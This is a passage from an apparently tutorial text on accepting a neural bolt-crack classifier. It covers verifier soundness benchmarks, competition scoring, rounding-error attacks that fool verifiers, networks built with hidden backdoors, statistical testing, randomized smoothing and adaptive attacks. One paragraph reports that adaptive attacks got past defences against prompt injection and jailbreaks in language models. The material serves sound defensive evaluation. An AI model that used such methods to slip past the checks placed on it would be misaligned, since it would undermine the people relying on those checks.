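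1. They generated random inputs with labels. For ten of them, they picked a point near the edge of the perturbation set and assigned it a wrong label.
2. They trained the network to give the wrong label at that point, by a very small margin, and the right label at every nearby input that an attack program tried.
3. They ran much stronger attacks, including AutoAttack, and discarded each planted counterexample that these attacks found.

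This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. Zhou and colleagues also included inputs without planted counterexamples, so that developers could not assume every property was false. A verifier that reports a proof for any of the 206 properties has a bug.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both "proved" all ten false properties of two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces blocks of values with their averages. (They did so when splitting on neurons, and made fewer mistakes when splitting the input ranges.) Both tools calculate bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the blocks lie edge to edge and gave wrong bounds without warning when they did not. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 29 false properties, 19 of them for vision transformers. Its developers suspected its connection to a commercial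 solver, but nobody has established the cause.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use the same library to calculate bounds, so both would have made the same mistake, and comparing their results would not have revealed it. An engineer who wants an independent check needs a verifier with separate code for calculating bounds.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs on SoundnessBench, although neither could handle its transformers. PyRAT proved 25 percent of the properties without planted counterexamples on the simplest convolutional networks, while α,β-CROWN proved 45 percent, and a tool that proves less has fewer chances to be wrong. Passing SoundnessBench is therefore useful evidence, but it does not show that a verifier is sound.

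### How the competition treats wrong answers

VNN-COMP's penalty of 150 points for a wrong answer, against 10 for a correct one, discourages guessing. If a tool guesses and is right with probability p, it gains on average only when

10p − 150(1 − p) > 0,

which requires p to be above 93.75 percent.

When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce a counterexample. The organisers run the counterexample's input through a standard program called ONNX Runtime, ignoring the output the tool reported, and check the result against the specification. This rule catches a false proof only if another tool refutes it. Ladner and colleagues say they will explore using the known answers in benchmarks that have them.

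Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance. One tool could prove the property as written while another found an input just outside the property's input limits, and both contradictory answers could count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to meet the specification exactly. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still scores, but its answer cannot refute another tool's proof. The organisers kept this allowance because a verifier and ONNX Runtime may round the same calculation differently.

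In the main track in 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a counterexample at least once. NeuralSAT had 94 such cases, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one, while Agate, an unfinished tool, had 955. Vibecheck, which its developers call "vibe-coded" (written by prompting an AI model), had none. The published count combines false proofs with missing counterexamples, so it is a poor guide to which tools are sound.

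### Rounding errors

Most verifiers use exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step. Suppose a computer keeps three digits, and the score of a cracked bolt is the sum of 100, 0.4 and −100. The exact score is 0.4, so a proof that the classifier answers "cracked" is correct in exact arithmetic. But the computer first adds 100 and 0.4, rounds the result to 100, then subtracts 100 and gets 0. A score of 0 means "intact", so the bolt passes. If the computer had added 100 and −100 first, it would have got 0.4.

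Networks usually compute with about seven digits, so their rounding errors are much smaller. But networks add up many numbers, in an order that depends on the software and the chip.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned floating-point errors into attacks. They started with 64 images for which MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming, had proved local robustness. They darkened each image until the proof only just held, then used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the network's answer. Finally, they made tiny random adjustments, within the permitted limits, until the running network gave a wrong answer.

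They tried this on 64 images with each of five PyTorch programs for computing convolutions, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. They succeeded most often, on 32 images, with a fast method called Winograd, which makes larger rounding errors. With each of the other four programs, they succeeded on between 8 and 18 images.

Few ordinary photographs lie so close to the limit of a proof, but the bolt supplier chooses which photographs to submit and can look for one that does. A less precise verifier gives some accidental protection, because it fails to prove properties that only just hold. CROWN could not prove robustness for any of the darkened images of handwritten digits, though it had for 29 of the 32 originals. This protection disappeared when Jia and Rinard also chose the network's weights. They built a network that CROWN reported as robust, and fooled the network in all five programs.

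### Networks designed to pass verification

An attacker who designs the network can cause much larger errors than ordinary rounding does. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a network with a neuron that computes ω − ω + 1, where ω is at least 2⁵⁴, or about 18 quadrillion. When the network runs, it adds the 1 last and gets 1. The solver inside MIPVerify added the terms in a different order, lost the 1 to rounding and got 0, so it missed a range of inputs that change the network's answer. The attack worked with all three solvers tested, for every combination of settings.

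Weights of that size look suspicious, so the researchers spread them over 20 or 50 layers, and the attack still nearly always worked. They also used the design to add a backdoor to a handwritten-digit classifier, triggered by a slightly bright pixel in the top left corner. Changing the weights by very small random amounts disabled this attack, but the researchers expected that other attacks were possible.

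Sound verifiers based on bound propagation do not have this solver weakness, but in 2025 researchers showed that a malicious designer can exploit the deployed program instead. In a simplified example, one neuron computes 256 + 1 − 256. With seven digits of precision, the result is 1. The compact number format bfloat16 cannot represent 257, so a chip that keeps its running total in bfloat16 gets 0. The designer can make the network work normally when this neuron gives 1 and swap the classes when it gives 0. A verifier can correctly prove the property for the seven-digit version, so improving that proof would not prevent the network from swapping the classes on the chip.

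### When the delivered system differs from the verified one

Honest suppliers also change networks after verifying them. They often quantise a network, storing its numbers with fewer digits so that it runs faster. Suppose this changes each weight of the bolt classifier by at most 0.002. With 100 pixels and a brightness of at most 1, the score of a photograph can change by up to 0.2. Before quantisation, a cracked bolt that scored 0.4 had a proof, because the supplier's edits could lower its score only to 0.1. After quantisation, the same edits could lower it to −0.1.

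A bolt that scored above 0.5 before quantisation is still safe. The original proof also holds for the quantised network whenever the proof's margin is larger than the greatest possible difference between the two networks' scores. An engineer can use a verifier to prove a limit on that difference, and VNN-LIB 2.0 can express this agreement property.

Preprocessing can also change which edits a proof covers. Suppose the manufacturer's program doubles the contrast of each uploaded photograph before classifying it. An edit of 0.03 in the file then reaches the classifier as a change of 0.06, which can lower the score by 0.6 instead of 0.3. A proof for changes of up to 0.03 at the classifier's input covers only edits of up to 0.015 in the file. The engineer should include the preprocessing in the network that the verifier checks, or convert the perturbation budget to match.

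To detect such differences, a tester can run the delivered system on the same inputs as the verified network, starting from the uploaded file, and compare the scores. The tester should also replay the verifier's counterexamples on the delivered system, which takes only one run each. Even if a counterexample doesn't make the system fail, an input very close to it may. Jia and Rinard's search tests a proof more stringently, but it needs many runs of the verifier and cannot show that no failure exists.

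### Proofs that allow for rounding

A verifier can account for rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. On the three-digit computer, 100 + 0.4 then lies between 100 and 101, and subtracting 100 leaves a score between 0 and 1. The verifier cannot prove that the score is above zero, which is correct because the program computes a score of 0.

This works only if the verifier follows the delivered program's order of operations or allows for every order. If the verifier added 100 and −100 first, it would get exactly 0.4 and report a proof that is false for the program. Jia and Rinard therefore want verifiers to state which programs their results apply to. They warn that switching to Winograd or a less precise chip can invalidate a proof that accounted for rounding in the original setup. In the report by Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT's developers describe their tool as sound for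 floating-point arithmetic, but a buyer should still ask which order of operations and number format this covers.

Jia and Rinard reject the shortcut of proving a property for slightly larger changes than the specification requires, because a verifier that doesn't account for its own rounding error gives no guarantee for the larger changes either.

Quantisation can remove the rounding problem if the supplier verifies the quantised network itself. If every brightness value is a multiple of 0.01 and every weight is a multiple of 0.1, every exact score is a multiple of 0.001. The program can then recover the exact score by rounding its result to the nearest multiple of 0.001, provided the accumulated rounding error is always below 0.0005. A deep network has to round this way at each layer. The coarser numbers may reduce accuracy. Jia and Rinard also noted in 2020 that researchers had studied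 robust training and verification much less for quantised networks than for ordinary ones.

### Proof certificates

A proof certificate is a record that lets a separate, simpler program check a proof. For a ReLU network, the certificate is a tree. Each fork splits the problem into cases by the sign of a neuron's input, and each leaf contains numbers that show why its case has no counterexample.

The small network with y = h₁ + h₂ and the property "y is at most 2.5" is a simple example. When z₁ and z₂ are both at least 0, y equals 2x₁. The leaf for this case records the number 2 next to the constraint x₁ ≤ 1. The checker multiplies both sides by 2 and gets 2x₁ ≤ 2, so y is at most 2, which satisfies the property. It does a similar calculation for each leaf and confirms that the forks cover every case. The checker does not need the code that the verifier used to choose the splits or find the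 numbers.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added certificates to Marabou and tested them on 113 ACAS Xu queries. The checker accepted every leaf for 97 of them. The other 16 certificates contained errors, although the properties were true. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) reports that over 99.99 percent of the 1.46 million leaves passed, and a separate SMT solver confirmed the rest. Producing and checking the certificates added little to the running time.

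Storage is a bigger obstacle because the number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that recording a whole proof may take a lot of memory even for small networks. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies ways to shrink these records.

The checker must also be correct. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* points out that Marabou's own checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors too. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rewrote it in Imandra, a language that also lets programmers prove their programs correct. Even a perfect checker would leave gaps. Marabou simplifies each query before it starts recording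 the proof, so the proof doesn't cover that step. A certificate also describes the network in exact arithmetic, so it doesn't rule out rounding errors in the delivered program.

Few buyers can insist on certificates yet. Ladner and colleagues call requiring them from competition entrants a longer-term goal.

### Tying the evidence to the delivered files

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing even one weight gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. The supplier's verification report should list the hashes of the network, the query, the preprocessing code and the software that runs the network. The delivered system can recalculate them when it starts and stop if any differ. This takes almost no effort, but a hash does not identify the chip, so the report must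 also name the hardware and its settings.

A quantised or retrained network has a new hash, which alerts the buyer to the change.

### What an acceptor should ask for

Before relying on a supplier's proof, the buyer should ask for:

- the specification and the hashes of all files that the proof depends on
- the verifier's name and version, with its results on SoundnessBench or another benchmark with known answers
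- a proof certificate, or a matching result from a second verifier that does not share the first one's code for calculating bounds
- the number format, software and hardware for which the proof accounts for rounding
- a proof for the quantised network itself, or a proved limit on how far its scores can differ from those of the verified network
- the results of replaying all counterexamples on the delivered system, including its preprocessing

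## Testing by sampling and by attack

When a verifier runs out of time or cannot handle the network, an engineer has to test the system with random samples and deliberate attacks, and draw conclusions from its outputs.

### How many random tests are enough

Suppose the bolt manufacturer wants to show that its classifier passes fewer than 1 in 1,000 cracked bolts. It picks n cracked bolts at random, photographs each one once and counts the failures. If every trial has the same unknown chance p of failing, independently of the others, then

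P(no failures in n trials) = (1 − p)^n.

A test run without failures can easily be luck. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example in *ProCerDCL* of a system that fails 1 percent of the time, which has a 37 percent chance of passing all 100 trials in a test.

The manufacturer therefore needs a sample so large that a classifier with p = 0.001 would get through it at most 5 percent of the time:

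0.999^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

If a system completes 2,995 trials without a failure, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million takes 2,995,731 trials. For a failure rate p, the number needed is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When p is small, this is close to 3/p, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. Showing a failure rate ten times lower therefore takes about ten times as many trials.

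The Clopper–Pearson bound extends this to tests in which some trials fail. After k failures in n trials, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5 percent:

(sum over i from 0 to k) of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. A computer solves this for p. When k = 0, only the term (1 − p)^n remains, which is the calculation above. The table gives the number of trials needed at 95 percent confidence.

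| Failures in the test | Rate below 1 in 100 | Rate below 1 in 1,000 | Rate below 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 3.00 million |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 4.74 million |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 | 6.30 million |

Allowing no failures keeps the test short but rejects many good classifiers. A classifier with a failure rate of one in 10,000 fails a tenth as often as the manufacturer allows, yet it has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. If the manufacturer runs 6,294 trials and allows two failures, the same classifier passes 97 percent of the time.

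These numbers hold only if the trials are independent and come from the bolts that the classifier will inspect. Ten photographs of one bolt are not independent, because a classifier that gets one wrong will probably get the others wrong too. The manufacturer can't retrain the classifier after a failure and keep the earlier successes, since they belong to a different classifier. It also can't repeat the whole test until the classifier passes, because a classifier that fails exactly 1 in 1,000 trials has a 5 percent chance of passing a single test but a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

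### Stopping a test early

In a sequential test, the tester checks results as they arrive and stops as soon as they support a conclusion. *Optimized Sequential Testing for Binary Ensemble Classifiers* (2026) traces sequential testing to Abraham Wald's work in 1945 and mentions its use in quality control and medical trials.

The ordinary bound is not valid if the tester checks it repeatedly during the test. Suppose the manufacturer plans to accept the classifier after 2,995 trials without a failure, but if there is exactly one failure, continues to 4,742 trials and accepts the classifier if there are no more. Both rules come from the table, and each alone errs at most 5 percent of the time. But a classifier that fails exactly 1 in 1,000 trials has about a 7.6 percent chance of passing one or the other, and every further check increases that chance.

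One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the checks. If the manufacturer plans ten checks, one every 600 trials, it can allow each a 0.5 percent chance of error, which keeps the total at or below 5 percent. A perfect classifier now needs 5,296 trials to pass instead of 2,995, so the manufacturer accepts it at the ninth check, after 5,400 trials. The manufacturer can reject a bad classifier much sooner, because four failures in the first 600 trials are enough, and a classifier that fails 2 percent of the time almost always has at least that many. Other methods use confidence sequences, which are bounds that stay valid at every check, so the error does not have to be divided.

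Li and colleagues built a test of this kind with three possible verdicts. Let θ be the highest acceptable failure rate and η a margin that the user chooses. The program

- accepts when the upper bound on p is at most θ
- rejects when the lower bound on p is above θ + η
- reports "none" if it reaches a fixed maximum number of trials without doing either.

Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections each have at most the probability that the user allows, but nothing limits how often the program reports "none".

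They used it to check whether compilers, which rewrite networks to run faster, change the networks' answers through rounding. For each image, they added random noise many times and compared the original network with the compiled one. With θ at 1 in 1,000, the test accepted 817 of 840 combinations of image and compiler, rejected 4 and left 19 undecided. Each acceptance applies only to that kind of noise around that image, and may also depend on how the program runs. On one small network, Li and colleagues found that 4 of 25,088 answers changed when the chip processed images one at a time instead of 256 at once.

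Deciding whether a rate is acceptable can take far fewer trials than measuring it. In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) calculated that a standard formula would require over 55 million samples to measure a rate to within about 0.001 at 99 percent confidence, which for one large network meant more than 1,083 hours on a graphics processor. But 44 trials without a failure are enough to show, at the same confidence, that a network's failure rate is below 10 percent. Their tool PROVERO uses this by trying easy decisions before hard ones. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, PROVERO needed 3.6 to 4.2 times as many samples as their single sequential test, although it gives a weaker guarantee when the true rate lies between θ and θ + η.

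### Estimating the chance of rare failures

Random noise of 0.03 per pixel flips the answer for the bolt that scores 0.2 with a probability of about 1.3 in a trillion. Plain sampling would need trillions of noisy copies to measure this. Multilevel splitting, a method from the 1950s, breaks such an event into steps that are each fairly common. If L₁, L₂, … , 0 are falling limits on the score, then

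P(score ≤ 0) = P(score ≤ L₁) × P(score ≤ L₂, given score ≤ L₁) × … × P(score ≤ 0, given score ≤ the previous limit).

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted the method to neural networks. For the bolt, it works like this:

1. Make 1,000 noisy copies of the photograph and keep the 100 with the lowest scores. The highest score among these becomes L₁, and the first factor is 0.1.
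2. Draw from the 100 survivors until there are 1,000 copies again, many of them duplicates.
3. Change the noise in each copy slightly at random, several times, and undo any change that lifts its score above the limit. This makes the copies differ again.
4. Keep the 100 lowest scores, set the next limit, and repeat until the limit reaches zero.

Multiplying the factors from eleven rounds at 0.1 and a twelfth at 0.13 gives 1.3 in a trillion. If each round makes ten changes to every copy, the calculation takes about 120,000 runs of the classifier.

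If failure is impossible, the limits never reach zero, so Webb and colleagues stop when the product falls below a chosen minimum and report the probability as zero. Any failing input the method finds is a counterexample, but a report of zero is only an estimate. The method relies on scores that fall gradually as inputs get closer to failing. If a developer hides the score by turning it into 0 or 1, the tester can't tell which copies are closer to failing. A backdoor can also escape notice if the score stays high until the complete trigger is present.

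### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Engineers had this problem with ordinary software long before machine learning. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the system would run for about 10 billion hours between failures on average. Testers would wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

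Finding and repairing faults does not avoid the wait. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why progress slows. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. The paper cites data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

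Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone should believe after a perfect test. For an observer with no earlier opinion about a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, they derive

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, but only a 0.1 percent chance of surviving a million. To have an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failure. Strong prior beliefs can shorten the test, but they then provide almost all of the confidence, so evidence is needed to support them. A good record on earlier projects provides surprisingly little of that evidence. By a similar formula, a development method that succeeded in all nine of its earlier projects has an expected chance of about 91 percent of succeeding in the tenth.

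Other writers think this conclusion is too pessimistic for some systems. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely but run quickly on a test bench. If a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure falls from over a million years to 1.3 years.

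The bolt classifier resembles this exception, because a computer can classify a photograph much faster than a supplier can deliver a bolt. Obtaining the photographs is harder. To show a failure rate below 1 in a million, the manufacturer needs about three million different cracked bolts, each with a label that someone has checked. At one bolt a minute, photographing them would take 5.7 years nonstop. Simulated or artificially altered photographs are easier to obtain, but testing on them bounds the failure rate only for images produced the same way.

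Even a very low failure rate protects only against chance, not against a supplier who chooses his edits.

### Randomized smoothing

Random samples can protect against deliberate changes if the classifier itself uses random noise. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) construct a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f. For an input x, g returns the answer that f gives most often when random noise is added to each pixel. The noise is Gaussian, meaning it follows a bell curve, and its standard deviation σ measures its typical size.

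Suppose f gives the most common answer on a share p_A of all noisy copies, and every other answer on at most a share p_B. Then no change to x with a total length below

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer of g. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With the cautious choice p_B = 1 − p_A, the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

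The proof considers the worst f that fits the known share. An attacker who adds a change of length d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The cloud before the shift and the cloud after it overlap heavily when d is small compared with σ, so f has to give the same answer on much of both. Cohen and colleagues show that the share can fall at most to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ).

As long as this is above one half, the original answer still has a majority.

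Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a deep network, so a program estimates it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the photograph and note the most common answer.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often that answer appears.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A that is too high with a probability of at most 0.001, by the Clopper–Pearson method.
4. If the bound is above one half, report the answer and the radius R. Otherwise, abstain.

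Suppose σ = 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the same answer. The lower bound on p_A is about 0.989, and Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.15. If an attacker makes a change of length 0.5, the share can fall from 98.9 percent to about 90 percent, which still leaves a large majority.

For the bolt photographs, this radius covers every change the supplier can make, because changing all 100 pixels by 0.03 gives a total length of 0.3. The method works less well for per-pixel limits on larger images. On a CIFAR-10 photograph, changing every colour value by 8 steps out of 255 gives a length of 1.74, which is outside the radius. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that ordinary Gaussian smoothing certifies only ball-shaped regions, and describes work on noise that fits other shapes.

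The certificate is statistical because the lower bound comes from a sample. With the settings above, each reported radius has at most a 0.1 percent chance of being too large. Among 10,000 photographs certified this way, up to ten false certificates would be unsurprising. More samples can lower the risk or increase the radius, but only slowly. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius cannot exceed about 1.9 for σ = 0.5, because a few noisy copies the program did not draw might get another answer.

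Certification is also slow. On a 2018 graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 photograph and 110 seconds for one from ImageNet. A prediction without a certificate needs fewer copies. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12 percent of ImageNet photographs because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1 percent. An attacker can cause an abstention by making a change just inside the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie. The manufacturer would have to send any bolt on which the system abstained to a human inspector.

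More noise extends the protection but makes photographs harder to recognise. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, ordinary accuracy fell from 67 to 44 percent as σ rose from 0.25 to 1. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier g, so it is lost if a supplier certifies g but delivers the original classifier f to save time.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a classifier's single label with a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. Suppose the manufacturer has 999 labelled photographs that it did not use for training and wants the set to contain the correct label 95 percent of the time.

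1. For each photograph, it computes a misfit, such as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to the right label.
2. It sorts the 999 misfits and takes the 950th smallest as the limit. In general, with n photographs and an error rate α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new photograph, it reports every label whose misfit is at or below the limit.

If the limit is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A photograph with probabilities of 0.6 for "cracked" and 0.4 for "intact" gets both labels, and an inspector can look at the bolt.

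The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the 999 old photographs and the new one is equally likely. The new photograph's misfit is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it is among the first 950 with 95 percent probability. The guarantee needs no assumption about the network. Photographs drawn independently from the same source are exchangeable. A photograph from a new camera may not be, and one that the supplier has edited to fool the classifier isn't.

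The 95 percent is also an average over all bolts. If a tenth of the bolts are cracked, the sets could contain the right label for every intact bolt but for only half of the cracked ones, and the average would still be 95 percent. The manufacturer should set a separate limit for cracked bolts, using only photographs of cracked bolts.

Verification tools can use the same idea to put limits on a network's outputs. One of the methods in NNV, an entrant in VNN-COMP 2025, uses conformal prediction to handle larger networks and inputs. According to its developers, cited by Kaulen and colleagues, this method gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox, another entrant, spreads sample points evenly over the allowed inputs, then searches near the points with the most extreme outputs for even more extreme ones. If it finds no violation, it can report the property as true, which its developer calls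 a high-confidence but unsound answer. The competition scored such an answer like a proof unless another tool produced a counterexample.

### Attacks as tests

A successful attack shows that a property does not hold, but if an attack fails, we can conclude only that this specific attack found no adversarial example, as Cohen and colleagues point out. Zhou and colleagues planted 206 counterexamples to test verifiers, and strong attacks missed all of them.

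Random noise is an unreliable substitute for an attack. Baluta and colleagues proposed measuring robustness by the largest random change at which only a tiny share of altered copies of an input fail, and reported that this measure agreed closely with the distances found by attacks. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on more networks and found a correlation of 0.85 or 0.93, depending on the compiler, for a small network that reads handwritten digits, but close to zero for a larger ImageNet network. Networks also tolerated random changes several times as large as the changes that attacks needed.

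Published defences show how misleading a failed attack can be. Developers tested defences against existing attacks and reported high robust accuracy, but other researchers then broke those defences with attacks designed for them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) broke defences in this way that had seemed strong because of gradient masking. It defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model.

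Developers began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, but these were often weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) again overturned published results. In one case, the developers' adaptive attack did barely better than an attack that ignored the defence. The study treats this as a warning sign, because knowledge of a defence should almost always help the attacker. The defence paper's main text and appendix also described the adaptive attack differently, and only the source code showed which version the developers had used.

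Adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence being tested, have also got past defences for language models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which covers instructions that an attacker hides in text the model will read, such as an email, notes that many academic evaluations of defences still rely on non-adaptive attacks. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported that stronger adaptive attacks got past defences against such hidden instructions and against jailbreaks, which are prompts that induce a model to break its rules.

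In these studies, the developers' own figures were a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. The studies do not show that every defence will fail, since they covered only a selection of the defences that others had proposed. A defence that survives several serious attacks deserves more trust than one that nobody has attacked.

### What makes an attack test credible

A buyer can learn something from a failed attack only if the attack had a fair chance of succeeding. The test report should therefore state how much the attack could change the input, the number of queries, the computing time, the hours of human work, and what the testers knew about the system. It should also show how the success rate changed with effort. If the attack fooled the classifier on 20 percent of photographs after 1,000 queries and on 30 percent after 2,000, the testers stopped too soon. If the rate stayed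 at 20 percent from 1,000 queries to 100,000, more queries of the same kind would probably not help, though a different attack might.

The testers should check that their attack works. One way is to raise the limit on changes until the attack is allowed to replace the whole photograph. It should then succeed every time. If it doesn't, its failures at smaller limits are not evidence that the system is robust.

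Evaluators need to adapt the attack to the complete system, including any detector or preprocessing, and try more than one approach. An attack that ignores the defence is useful only as a first check, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends counting the best attack for each image instead of reporting each attack separately. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on 30 of 100 photographs and another fools it on a different 30. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 70 percent, but counting both gives 40 percent.

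If the developer changes the defence after the test, the testers must attack the new version. Otherwise the developer can fix only the weaknesses the testers found and score well on the original test without making the system much safer.

Independent testers matter because a developer has little reason to keep searching once an attack fails. The buyer should choose or approve the testers, give them at least as much access as the attacker has in the threat model, pay them regardless of the result, and let them publish the result. The testers should hand over their programs and every counterexample so that someone else can repeat the test or continue it with a larger budget.

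Random sampling makes the result of an attack more precise. Suppose two outside testers are given the bolt classifier's weights, 299 randomly chosen cracked bolts and 200 hours each, and they can't make the classifier pass any of the bolts by changing the images by up to 0.03 per pixel. If they fixed their method before seeing the bolts, the manufacturer can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the method works on fewer than 1 in 100 cracked bolts from the same population. The bound doesn't apply to better methods that others may find later.

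## Combining proofs and test results in an acceptance decision

The manufacturer can combine proofs, which each cover only one photograph, with random testing, which covers only chance changes, by drawing photographs of cracked bolts at random and running the verifier on each. The share it proves safe gives a lower bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the share of all cracked bolts that are safe from every allowed edit. Certified accuracy with a confidence bound is therefore a statistical claim about the photographs, but it accounts for the worst allowed edit to each one.

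### A worked acceptance test

Suppose the manufacturer replaces its linear bolt classifier with a deep network, which takes longer to verify. The property stays the same. The network must answer "cracked" for a photograph of a cracked bolt and for every version of it in which each pixel changes by at most 0.03. The manufacturer picks 1,000 cracked bolts at random from its deliveries and photographs each one once. A verifier and an attack program then get ten minutes per photograph, with these results:

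| Result | Photographs |
|---|---|
| Property proved | 800 |
| Wrong answer before any edit | 50 |
| Counterexample found | 70 |
| No answer within the time limit | 80 |

Let q be the share of all cracked bolts whose photographs have the property, and K the number of such photographs in the sample. Nobody knows K, but it is at least 800, because those have proofs, and at most 880, because the other 120 lack the property. If the manufacturer knew K, the Clopper–Pearson method would give it a lower limit L(K) and an upper limit U(K) on q, each wrong at most 2.5 percent of the time. Both limits rise with K, so whenever they are right,

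L(800) ≤ L(K) ≤ q ≤ U(K) ≤ U(880).

L(800) is 0.774, the value of q at which a sample would contain 800 or more photographs with the property only 2.5 percent of the time. U(880) is 0.900, the value at which a sample would contain 880 or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time. So q lies between about 0.77 and 0.90, with 95 percent confidence.

The network passes if the contract requires at least 75 percent of cracked bolts to be safe from edits, and fails if it requires 92 percent. A requirement of 80 percent remains undecided, and the contract should specify in advance what happens in that case.

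Adding more photographs would probably not be enough to show whether the network meets the 80 percent requirement. With 10,000 photographs and the same proportion of each result, the limits would be 0.79 and 0.89. The lower limit would stay below 0.80 for a sample of any size if the verifier proved only 80 percent of it. The manufacturer should first work on the 80 photographs that have neither a proof nor a counterexample, by giving the verifier more time, trying a second verifier or running a stronger attack. If 30 of them are proved, the lower limit rises to 0.805 and the network passes. If all 80 turn out to have counterexamples, the limits become 0.774 and 0.824, and the manufacturer needs a larger sample to decide.

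This extra work on the same photographs does not lower confidence, because the chain of inequalities holds for any number of proofs and counterexamples. The manufacturer can therefore keep running verifiers until it has an answer. But adding photographs after seeing the results lowers confidence, for the same reason that repeated checks do in a sequential test. If the manufacturer wants the option of a second batch, it should divide the permitted error between the two batches beforehand.

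Each certificate from randomized smoothing has a chance of being false, so using them requires a small correction. Suppose the 800 proofs were such certificates, each with at most a 0.1 percent chance of being false. The chance of five or more false certificates in 1,000 attempts is below 0.4 percent. The manufacturer can therefore count 796 instead of 800, which lowers the limit from 0.774 to 0.770, and claim 94.6 percent confidence instead of 95.

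The result protects the manufacturer against a supplier who chooses the edits, but not if the supplier also chooses the bolts. Suppose q is 0.90, the best value the test allows, and a supplier has 20 cracked bolts. The chance that some edit would get at least one of them passed is 88 percent, and a supplier who knows the weights can look for that edit before submitting anything. The threat model therefore has to state who picks the starting input. If the manufacturer draws bolts from each delivery itself and takes the photographs under supervision, the supplier loses this choice.

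### Weighting regions by how often they occur

The acceptance test treats the population as a single group. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the possible inputs into small cells instead. They estimate how often the classifier fails within each cell and weight the result by how often inputs from that cell occur in use. The list of these weights is the operational profile. If wᵢ is the weight of cell i and λᵢ its failure rate, then

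overall failure rate = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₘλₘ.

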